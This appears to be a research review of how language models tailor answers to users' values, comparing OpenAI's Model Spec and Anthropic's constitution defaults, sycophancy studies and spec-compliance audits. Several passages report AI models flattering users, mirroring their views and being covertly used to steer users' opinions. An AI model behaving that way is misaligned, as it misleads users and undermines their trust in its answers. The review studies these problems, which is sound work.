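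Dong and colleagues found that their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested theirs on planning household tasks for simulated users with particular preferences. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than a model that always asked. These tasks have a known right answer for each user, so the value of an action is much easier to score than the value of an answer about taxes.

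A model that asked about values before every request would waste most of its questions. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 92 sought advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values, such as independence and tradition. If each question makes a user worse off by 0.3 units, asking all 10,000 users makes them worse off by 3,000 units in total, and the 23 would each have to gain about 130 units to offset this. The true number of conflicts is probably higher, because the count leaves out other kinds of request and conflicts that emerge later in a conversation. Still, the model needs some way to recognize the few cases that call for a question.

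### Whether questions improve answers

A model can learn something about a person's moral views from even a short exchange. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question each person for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The model then predicted each person's judgments on new cases. Other participants instead described their preferences in a paragraph or labeled examples. The study had 388 participants in all.

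On the bread question, asking users questions produced significantly better predictions than GPT-4 made with no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions also did better than written paragraphs in all three subjects, but the study was too small to establish the difference for moral judgments. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. They did not always know their own preferences in advance. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A user's saved instructions could be incomplete in the same way.

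The researchers also checked whether the questions changed people's opinions. Participants who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much like those who had written paragraphs. This check matters because a leading question about values could create a preference instead of revealing one the person already had.

Asking better questions can reduce how many a user has to answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to find out details known to simulated users. Then 76 people each described a photograph to the assistant, which asked questions before generating an image to match it. People could stop answering at any time. The trained version produced closer matches than the untrained one, and people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90. The questions and answers were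 longer, but each round took about 94 seconds less. There was no significant improvement in rounds where people answered one question or none.

The target in that study was a fixed photograph that people could look at throughout. Someone who has not decided what they think about a wealth tax has no fixed view to describe, and may form one while answering questions.

How a product presents its questions affects whether users like being asked. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied people with real health concerns. In a first set of interviews, 8 of 10 participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering. In a second set, the assistant put its questions within or after long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

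The researchers then built a version that kept its questions in the main conversation and showed its best answer so far in a separate column. They compared it with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in a study where 130 people each used both. Participants found the questioning assistant more helpful and better tailored to them, but they showed no clear preference when asked which they would use for a future topic. The two assistants also differed in layout, so the benefit may not have come from the questions alone.

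Asking people questions can also make them less careful with the assistant's response. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision. Everyone saw one sound response and two that each broke a requirement stated at the start. For example, a response might suggest a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

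| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also accepted more responses, both correct and faulty. They accepted 60% of faulty responses when the mistake concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. All the responses followed the preferences people had given, so the experiment measures the combined effect of being asked and getting a tailored response. If the effect carries over to politics, someone who has told a model that they favor a wealth tax might check its claims about revenue less carefully.

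### How cues change the answer

Instead of asking, a model can use what the user has already revealed. In human-written text, opinions tend to appear alongside particular jobs, places and ways of speaking. A language model learns these associations because they help it predict what comes next, so a cue can make one opinion more likely in its answer even when nobody intended it to. The survey studies found that the language of the prompt can have this effect. A product's memory of earlier conversations provides more cues. OpenAI's published rules for its models allow context to change some defaults.

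Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference an ideal guesser would draw. Suppose that 15% of people who favor the tax mention belonging to a trade union, and 5% of those who oppose it do. If 60% of users favor the tax, the probability that a user who mentions a union favors it is

(0.60 × 0.15) / (0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

With the earlier payoffs, arguing for the tax is now worth 0.82 to the curious user, compared with 0.80 for the balanced answer. A model that maximizes expected value would therefore give every union member a one-sided answer instead of a balanced one. The average gain would be only 0.02, and 18% of union members would get an argument from values they reject. For the email, asking would still gain 1.8, so the cue is not strong enough to replace a question.

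Inference can also build on a few direct answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It asks a new user a few questions and predicts the rest of their profile. Its responses were 80.8% aligned with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions. Needing so few questions is the best argument for inference, since most people will not fill in a long questionnaire. The tasks involved medical, mathematical, social and commonsense reasoning, where a typical preference might be for more or less detail. Predicting someone's view on taxes from their view on abortion uses the same method, but a wrong prediction is more likely to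 offend them.

Models make more errors when inferring the preferences of people who differ from the stereotype of their group. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can infer users' preferences from earlier chats. Leading models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Accuracy was 17.5% when the models had to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's own. For example, if a user once asked for help with a relative's letter against the wealth tax, the assistant might later assume that the user opposes the tax too.

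*PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 models on 10 tasks with invented users and found that, in 29.0% of cases, a simple attempt to personalize a response suited the user's preferences less well than a generic response did. The generic responses did not serve individual users well either, so the result supports better personalization as much as it supports a fixed default.

The clearest way to isolate a cue is to keep the request the same and change only the information the model gets about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests models on the same 3,298 items under 13 conditions. Some conditions supply a user profile, which may or may not match the item, and some supply a long earlier conversation. Comparing matched with mismatched profiles separates the effect of a particular identity from the effect of having any profile. An earlier conversation about technical subjects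 shows how much of a change comes from length alone. Without these controls, a researcher could mistake the effect of a longer prompt for an inference about the user's values.

Cues about a user can affect more than the opinions a model expresses. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on covertly racist decisions based on people's dialect, biased financial advice based on implied gender, and chatbot recommendations that vary with the user's identity. Here the cue may change what help a person gets, even though it is weak evidence of what they value.

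### Fitting the user or flattering them

Memory can make a model more agreeable as well as better informed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, in which a model approves too readily of what the user says, from perspective sycophancy, in which its answers mirror the user's outlook. Memory profiles were associated with more agreement sycophancy, and contexts that revealed more about the user led to more perspective sycophancy. But memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it builds profiles poorly, and user contexts did not increase it in GPT 5.1.

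*OP-Bench* (2026) treats excessive deference as a failure of personalization. Its test items include exaggerated value claims written to fit a user's profile and invite agreement. For example, a user whose profile mentions support for higher taxes might say that nobody honest could oppose them. A well-adapted response could take the user's support for higher taxes as given and still reject the claim that all opponents are dishonest.

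Defenders and critics of inference partly disagree about what counts as a good answer. The calculation above rated an argument based on the user's own values highest. That is reasonable for the email, because the user wants the representative to know their opinion. It is more doubtful for the curious question, since the user may want to learn what other people think. In that case, tailoring the answer to the user's values would make it worse, even if the model guessed them perfectly. The same problem appeared with Overton answers, where models covered fewer claims once the user revealed a belief.

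Inferring values from context also makes the default harder to see. Users and journalists can compare and complain about a balanced answer that everyone gets, but if the answer depends on a remembered chat about union dues, a user can't easily tell that someone else would have heard the other side. *Model vs. User* (2026) warns that developers could covertly use value-steering methods to nudge users towards particular positions, and encourages developers to be open about when they use these methods.

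The model can state its assumption so that the user can correct it, for example, "I've assumed you support the tax. If not, I can argue the other side." Nguyen-Hien and colleagues explain why this can be better than asking first. But it only helps if users notice the statement. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they later reported having noticed the mistake, and 92% when they reported having missed it. The health interviews suggest that a sentence at the end of a long answer is easy to miss, so the assumption should probably come first or appear separately.

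Another remedy is to adapt the style of an answer but not its substance. A tax accountant and a school student could then get different vocabulary and examples but the same arguments about the wealth tax. The boundary is not always clear, because a shorter answer for someone who likes brevity may leave out an argument. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* proposes a less strict version for political discussions, in which the model acknowledges the user's views and introduces other perspectives where appropriate. That would help a user who wants to be understood without being agreed with, but it is an untested recommendation based on the paper's results.

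A developer can also tell the model to use only what people have knowingly provided. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over time, gave models summaries of earlier conversations and answers to questionnaires, and told them not to speculate further about the person. This avoids some guesses, but it also means ignoring cues that a considerate human would use. The instruction applied throughout, so the study does not show how much difference it made.

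### The assumptions that remain

A model that asks or infers still needs a starting belief about what users want. For a new user, that belief usually comes from other people, as it does with a personalized reward model. In the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model proposes several interpretations of what the user might mean and weights each one, so an interpretation it doesn't propose cannot affect the decision. Someone must also set the penalty for interrupting the user and the score for a balanced answer. Lowering that score from 0.8 to 0.5 was enough to make the model ask the curious user a question.

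Without such a rule, whether a model asks depends on habits from training. In the health study, the ordinary assistant asked no questions in 90.1% of its first responses. When M R and colleagues let their trained models decide when to stop asking, the models recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details from simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general-purpose reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as they spent more effort on reasoning. Models that reason better may therefore make more elaborate guesses instead of asking more questions.

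The wording of a question also carries assumptions. "Do you want taxes on the wealthy to rise or fall?" leaves out people who would keep them as they are and those who would prefer a religious levy. An open question avoids this but takes more effort to answer. Even a clear answer may not guide the model's behavior for long. *Model vs. User* found that the models it tested leaned towards universalism (concern for all people and nature) and self-direction (independent thought and choice) at baseline, and that the effects of steering them towards other values often faded or reversed during a conversation. This was less of a problem with some steering methods. Language models played the users in these tests, so conversations with real people may differ.

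Users can also ignore a question or reply that they just want an answer. The model then has to respond with the belief it started with, and the developer must decide in advance what that response should be.

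## How published model specifications set defaults

When a user ignores the model's question, the model uses the defaults its developer chose. Some developers have published theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a document describing how the company wants its models to behave, including when nobody has given them instructions. Anthropic calls its counterpart for Claude models a constitution. OpenAI relies mostly on written rules with a fixed order of priority, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment.

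### Levels of authority

The October 27, 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. In this scheme, a "developer" is a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models, not OpenAI itself.

| Level | Who writes the instructions | What can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nothing in a conversation | No political persuasion tailored to a particular person or group |
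| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or a system message | Only OpenAI | Operate within applicable law |
| Developer | The application's developer, or OpenAI as a default | The developer's explicit instruction | Discuss only recipes |
| User | The user, or OpenAI as a default | An explicit instruction from the user or developer | Present contested questions objectively |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | An explicit instruction, or context | Avoid swearing |

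The model first collects every instruction that might apply, from the Model Spec and the conversation. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. It follows the rest.

Quoted text, web pages and the results of software tools have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. This rule applies to user profiles that an application pastes into the prompt. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant receives a customer's preferences in quotation marks, with an instruction to use them for style only. The preferences include a particular closing phrase and a request for any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should use the phrase and refuse the discount. A developer could use the same method to let a profile change the vocabulary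 of a political answer but not its arguments.

The difference between the bottom two levels matters most for a user who has given no values. Context can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing even though it doesn't mention swearing. Objectivity is a user-level default, which context cannot override this way. A user who asks about taxes and has mentioned belonging to a trade union should still get a balanced answer, even if most union members favor higher taxes. Stating an opinion doesn't override the default either, and OpenAI has a separate user-level rule that the model should not change its position merely to agree with the user.

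OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why some defaults are harder to change than others. Tone and style can adapt to the situation, but truthfulness and objectivity should not "quietly drift based on vibes" because people need to be able to rely on them. An explicit instruction leaves a visible record that the user asked for something different.

An instruction can be partly explicit and partly implicit. In another example from the October 2025 edition, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear about both sides. The model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation, explains that balance is its default, and says the user can ask for the same treatment in future conversations. The user has explicitly rejected the default, but the model still has to infer the user's perspective from the earlier conversation.

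OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later editions. The December 18, 2025 edition added principles for users under 18. The August 18, 2026 edition clarified how the model should treat teenagers who form a relationship with it and how it should handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities. Neither entry lists changes to the levels of authority, the objectivity rule or the assumptions about users. However, both editions contain small edits that the notes do not itemize, so the current wording of those passages may differ slightly.

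### One question under different instructions

OpenAI uses the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" to show how the levels work. Affirmative action means policies that favor groups that have faced discrimination, for example in university admissions. The October 2025 edition gives example answers for the first and third rows of this table, and the other two rows follow from its general rules.

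| Instructions | What decides the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | OpenAI's user-level default | The model offers to present different views, or briefly gives the case for and the case against |
| The user asks for an argument against it | The user's explicit instruction | The model argues against it |
| The application developer tells the model to answer as an opponent | The developer's instruction | "No", followed by an argument |
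| The developer tells the model to answer as an opponent, and the user asks for both sides | The developer's instruction, which outranks the user's | The model argues against it, and should probably mention that it cannot give both sides |

In the third case, OpenAI classifies the neutral answer as a violation, because the model would be ignoring the developer. The same response can therefore be correct or incorrect depending on text the user never sees. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has replaced the default. It generally allows this, but warns that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies.

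The last row relies on an example in which a developer tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometers. By analogy, a user who asks for both sides of the affirmative action debate would learn that there is a restriction, while a user who simply asks the question gets "No" and has no reason to suspect a restriction.

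OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects developers who restrict users too much to do worse in a competitive market. This is reasonable for restrictions that users notice, such as a refusal to discuss competitors' products. It is less convincing for a hidden political slant, since users won't switch products over a bias they haven't detected. The concern is smaller when the context reveals the slant, as it would on the website of a campaign against affirmative action.

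OpenAI makes stronger promises about ChatGPT, its own consumer product, including never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages. The October 2025 edition also says that customization, personalization and localization in such products should never override principles above the guideline level. Read literally, this would stop a user from asking ChatGPT for a one-sided answer, which the objectivity rule expressly allows. The promise makes more sense as a limit on what OpenAI, third parties and automatic features such as memory can do unless the user asks.

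OpenAI's Model Spec limits how far a model may tailor political persuasion to a user, even when the user asks for it. In one example, a man says that he is 41, has two young daughters, cares about AI policy and is thinking of voting for Candidate X, and he asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests, but no persuasion tailored to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A user who says only that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind should get the argument, even though they have revealed far less about their values.

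### Why OpenAI writes defaults down

OpenAI argues that working out defaults from broad goals, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, is impractical during a conversation and makes a model less predictable. A user who asks for code may want an explanation or only a program that runs. When a user asks to debate politics, staying neutral can conflict with helping them explore ideas freely. A written default settles such cases in advance, and application developers can still change it.

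In its March 2026 account, OpenAI adds that a public document lets people tell a bug from an intended behavior. Someone who gets a balanced answer about taxes can look up the objectivity rule and see that OpenAI intended it. But the rule may not have caused the answer, because training on pooled preferences can also produce a balanced answer, whatever the company has written. The document also gives OpenAI's teams a common vocabulary and evaluators a list of behaviors to test.

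In the same account, OpenAI considers whether more capable models will make written defaults unnecessary. It agrees that some rules exist only because earlier models made mistakes. For instance, it once told models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, which they now do unprompted. The August 2026 edition accordingly removes outdated guidance for older models. But OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot determine which values should prevail when people disagree. On this view, better models would need fewer instructions about arithmetic but just as many about contested questions such as euthanasia. The argument is sound, but it shows only that somebody has to choose, not that OpenAI should make the choice or that a fixed rule is the best way to express it.

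### The user the model should assume

Under the heading "Assume best intentions", the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". One purpose is to avoid asking users trivial questions. In one example, a user asks for a plan for a business trip to London, and the model assumes nonstop flights. In another, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model answers for the city in New York State and mentions that there are other Rochesters.

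In OpenAI's phrase, "reasonable" excludes some goals and "average" summarizes the rest. OpenAI does not name the population, which could be ChatGPT's users, the adults of one country or everyone alive. For flights and cities, the average works like a majority default, because the model picks what most people probably want. People who want something else are only slightly inconvenienced if the model states its assumption and they can correct it. No comparable average of views on abortion or taxes would satisfy most people, and for those questions the default comes mainly from the objectivity rule.

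OpenAI also says the model should assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity, unless it has evidence to the contrary. OpenAI presents these as assumptions, not findings about its users, so they reflect its own view of what people want or ought to want. Self-actualization is more contentious than kindness, because some traditions put duty to family or God before developing one's own potential. It also resembles self-direction, one of the values that *Model vs. User* found models already lean towards.

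Two of OpenAI's examples suggest how strong a "weak" preference is:

- A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and mention regulation, without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.
- A user who is tired of missing promotions asks for a resignation letter. The model remembers that the user is saving for a home, and should raise this before drafting anything.

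In the first case, the assumption that users care about human flourishing has almost no effect. In the second, the assumption that users care about their long-term goals delays what the user asked for. This may be because the user mentioned the home, so the model is relying on evidence about this person as well as a general assumption about people. OpenAI says the model should respect the user's decision after raising the concern.

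These assumptions appear in a root-level section of the Model Spec, which users and application developers cannot remove, but OpenAI says they are only defaults and must never override explicit or implicit instructions. Users and developers can therefore override the assumed values in a conversation, but the model starts the next one with them again.

### Which moral questions stay open

For most moral questions, OpenAI wants the model to describe relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Its example is whether euthanasia should be legal. For fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, the model should clearly state that they are wrong.

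OpenAI's default is neutrality, with an exception for questions it treats as closed, and applying that exception requires aggregating people's views. OpenAI identifies closed questions by reference to human rights rather than a percentage of agreement, which leaves the decision to whoever defines those rights. A model could rely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is an agreement among governments, or on its training text, which reflects the opinions of the people who wrote most about the subject. The two sources would give the same answer on slavery but might differ on the death penalty, which many governments still use and many campaigners consider a violation of the right to life.

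OpenAI also wants the model to answer directly when there is no moral ambiguity or "valid opposing perspective". The word "valid" means that disagreement alone does not make a question open. In one example, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. The model should say yes, although OpenAI notes that this may offend some people.

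Some of the other direct answers could be more controversial. If a user asks whether it's okay to enjoy reading explicit erotica with his wife, the model should say that it's perfectly okay if both are comfortable with it. Many religious conservatives would disagree, but the answer doesn't mention their view. If someone asks whether it's okay to celebrate Independence Day, the model should again say yes, and OpenAI rejects an answer that brings up the nation's failings. In both cases the model defers to the user's own choice, as long as it seems private. This is easy to defend as respect for personal freedom, but it is not morally neutral.

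A user can also insist that the model take a side. In OpenAI's example, the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin and answers "yes". A survey that forces a model to choose one option may therefore record an answer the developer intended to be arbitrary, which is another reason to be cautious about measuring political views with multiple-choice questions.

### How much space each view gets

When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to present the strongest arguments for each and to give the perspectives attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI provides no formula for weighing acceptance against evidence.

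Suppose that 80% of the public accepts view A and 20% accepts view B, but a fair assessment of the evidence would give A 30% of the weight and B 70%. A model writing a 300-word answer could divide it between the two views in several ways.

| Rule | Words for A | Words for B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 240 | 60 |
| Evidence only | 90 | 210 |
| Average of the two weights | 165 | 135 |
| Product of the two weights, rescaled | 189 | 111 |

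The result also depends on whose acceptance counts. If 80% of experts accepted B, B would get most of the space under every rule. OpenAI's emphasis on views "supported by reliable sources" suggests that experts should count for more on factual questions. On a question about values, evidence may not favor either side, in which case the rule comes close to dividing space by popularity.

OpenAI's own example is much closer to giving two sides equal space than to dividing the space by acceptance. The October 2025 edition includes a model answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", with 54 words for the increase and 64 against it, followed by a sentence about balancing revenue, economic impact, fairness and efficiency. In the invented country where 60% favor the increase and 30% oppose it, dividing those 118 words by acceptance would give supporters about 79.

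The answer also includes only some of each side's arguments. It cites revenue, better public services and ability to pay for supporters, and investment, growth and capital flight for opponents. It omits the arguments that people have a right to what they earn and that great fortunes give their owners too much political power. People who hold those views might say that the answer does not represent them, even though it devotes a paragraph to their side.

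OpenAI has a guideline that no topic is off limits, so a model cannot satisfy the objectivity rule by avoiding a subject altogether. OpenAI reasons that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic endorses the status quo. Context can override the guideline. For example, a recipe app's assistant can decline to discuss taxes, even if the developer never mentioned politics, because the app's purpose implies that the subject is out of scope.

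### Anthropic's constitution and the model's judgment

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It contains a small number of hard constraints that nobody can remove, but Anthropic otherwise prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing detailed rules. The constitution includes reasons for most of its instructions. Anthropic argues, for example, that a model trained to follow a rule such as always recommending professional help, even when doing so helps nobody, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

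Anthropic's constitution for Claude has defaults that operators and users can change within limits Anthropic sets. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, can switch default behaviors on or off and decide how much their users can adjust. This order of authority is less strict than OpenAI's, because users keep some protections whatever the operator says. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere.

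Anthropic's default on contested political questions resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. Operators can change this, for instance by having Claude write one-sided material for debate practice. In an example answer from the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's specification, the assistant says it has no opinion on affirmative action, whereas Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one.

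Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly even if some people won't like it. Disagreement from a small group can keep a question open if its members are reasonable and informed, but a factual error doesn't make a question open however many people share it. Whether a question qualifies depends almost entirely on who counts as reasonable and informed, and Anthropic leaves much of that judgment to Claude.

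The constitution also suggests an exercise for deciding how to answer a message, mainly a potentially harmful one. Claude should imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send it and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them, rather than assume one average user. As with personalized reward models, an answer that suits the average user can score badly when each person is considered separately. Imagining the whole range also lets Claude give extra weight to rare but serious harms, which an average hides.

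A written rule is easier to check and criticize than a model's judgment, whose results people can discover only by testing the model. But judgment can handle cases that no rule anticipated. OpenAI says that training models to obey only the instructions they consider good for society would put the company in charge of morality at a very broad level. The difference between the two approaches is one of degree, since OpenAI agrees that explicit rules will not capture everything that matters, and Anthropic's few hard constraints are strict rules.

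### Federal rules on ideological neutrality

A large customer can also influence defaults. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to language models that US federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when people ask for facts or analysis, and should be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favor ideological dogmas. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

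Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A federal employee could therefore ask a model to argue for affirmative action. OpenAI's Model Spec would let an application developer instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, but that instruction would be hard to reconcile with the order unless users were told about it.

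In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to put the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so a company that wants to sell to the government can use its published specification as evidence.

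The order leaves the government, as the buyer, to judge which positions are ideological, and does not specify a population whose views the model should balance. A different administration could keep the word "neutral" and name different dogmas. The rules cover only what agencies buy, and a company could meet them with a separate system prompt for government customers. But giving everyone the same default might be simpler, and then one country's purchasing rules would affect users who cannot vote there.

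### Whether models follow their specifications

OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Part of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. Training can also accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the document, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new setting.

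*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. In its main test, a company's own models judged whether responses from one of its models followed the company's specification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against Anthropic's constitution at the time, which predates the January 2026 version. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's specification, with lower scores on some important statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation.

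The five-point difference is weak evidence that Anthropic's models were better at following a specification, because the two companies' models were following different documents, and a vague principle is easier to satisfy than a precise one. Using a company's own model as the judge tests whether the company's specification, the model's responses and the model's judgments are consistent, but the responding model and the judge may misinterpret the specification in the same way. The averages also combine political questions with many other kinds of behavior, so they do not show how often a model keeps its default on taxes.

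*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, released in March 2026. The suite is designed to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved broadly over successive models, but that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies they had no chance to learn. Such a suite can reveal rules that models neglect, but a few examples per rule cannot establish how often a model breaks each one.

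Two studies described earlier provide more direct evidence about political defaults. Stray and colleagues found that liberals liked GPT 5.4's default answers more than conservatives did, and that telling the model to be balanced nearly closed the gap. OpenAI's rule does not require equal approval, since evidence and acceptance also count. Still, the model could evidently write answers that both sides found fair, and telling it to be balanced should have changed little if it was already balanced by default. Fisher and colleagues found the opposite problem in GPT-4o, which often did not directly answer human rights questions that they considered settled.

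Some failures come from the specification instead of the training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favor one legitimate value over another, such as a business's profits over fairness to its customers. The researchers gave the scenarios to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored how strongly each response favored each value, and found that the models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

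The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five OpenAI models violated the document 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where models disagreed strongly as in other scenarios. Random errors should have been more scattered. The researchers found passages that contradicted each other or left too much open, and the language models they used as judges often disagreed about whether a response complied. They designed the scenarios to put values in conflict, so the results are weak evidence of how often problems arise in ordinary conversations. But where two rules conflict or a rule has several defensible readings, more training cannot make a model comply until the developer decides what the rules mean.

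## Whether users change the defaults

A model specification governs how a model treats people who give it no other instructions, so its influence depends on how many such people there are. Designers often say that most users never change a default. This is plausible for chat assistants, but no AI company appears to have published the share of its users who have set a political outlook, moral view or other value, and no independent study seems to have measured it. The available evidence concerns other settings in the same products, instructions people type during conversations, and defaults in fields such as pensions and web search.

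The claim is also ambiguous. A user who never opens the settings menu may still tell the model how to answer in most of their conversations. Another may have saved an instruction to write short sentences, which changes a setting but doesn't affect what the model says about taxes.

### Saved settings

Custom instructions are standing instructions that a user can save. They can express the widest range of values of any personalization feature listed in *Offscript* (2025) because the user writes them in free text. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) presented the feature as a response to complaints about having to start each conversation afresh. Only Plus subscribers had it at first, but it now comes with every plan and applies to all chats, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Free users can save 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, which is enough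 to describe a political outlook.

OpenAI can evidently tell which users have written custom instructions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and compared those with and without custom instructions. It found no meaningful difference in how often their conversations contained emotional cues, such as seeking support. The comparison doesn't show how common custom instructions are or what people put in them.

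*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), part of OpenAI's broader usage research, used language models to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations by topic, purpose, and whether it was for work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends this kind of analysis to September 2026 and breaks the results down by region, age and type of first name, but not by personalization setting.

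Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, came closer to measuring users' actual settings. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The ChatGPT questionnaire asked how many memories the product had saved, whether participants had known about the memory feature, and what their custom instructions contained. The paper does not report the answers, and they would overstate the share of users who change the defaults, because participants had to switch memory on and the questionnaire invited them to write custom instructions, if they wanted any, before copying them out. Of the 1,606 people who started, 800 finished, and some dropped out because they did not want to create an account or log in. Those people are probably among the least likely to have saved any settings.

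Other researchers have studied only people who customize. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) searched four Reddit forums for posts about custom instructions and personalization, and used a language model to extract instructions from the comments. The model returned nothing for comments whose writers said they used no instructions. The collection can therefore show what enthusiasts ask for, but not what share of users they make up.

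### Choosing a model

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day.

That percentage understates how common the choice was among people who could make it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Free users presumably count towards the total but could not select the model. If 5% of users paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a user revolt against GPT-4o's retirement, partly because users found the newer model cold.

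Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave similar figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In August 2025 he wrote that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The increase followed the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI described as a single system that switches automatically between fast answers and longer reasoning. Altman did not separate people who selected reasoning from people whose questions the system switched to reasoning automatically. If automatic switching caused much of the increase, the figures show how much a product's choices can change what people use.

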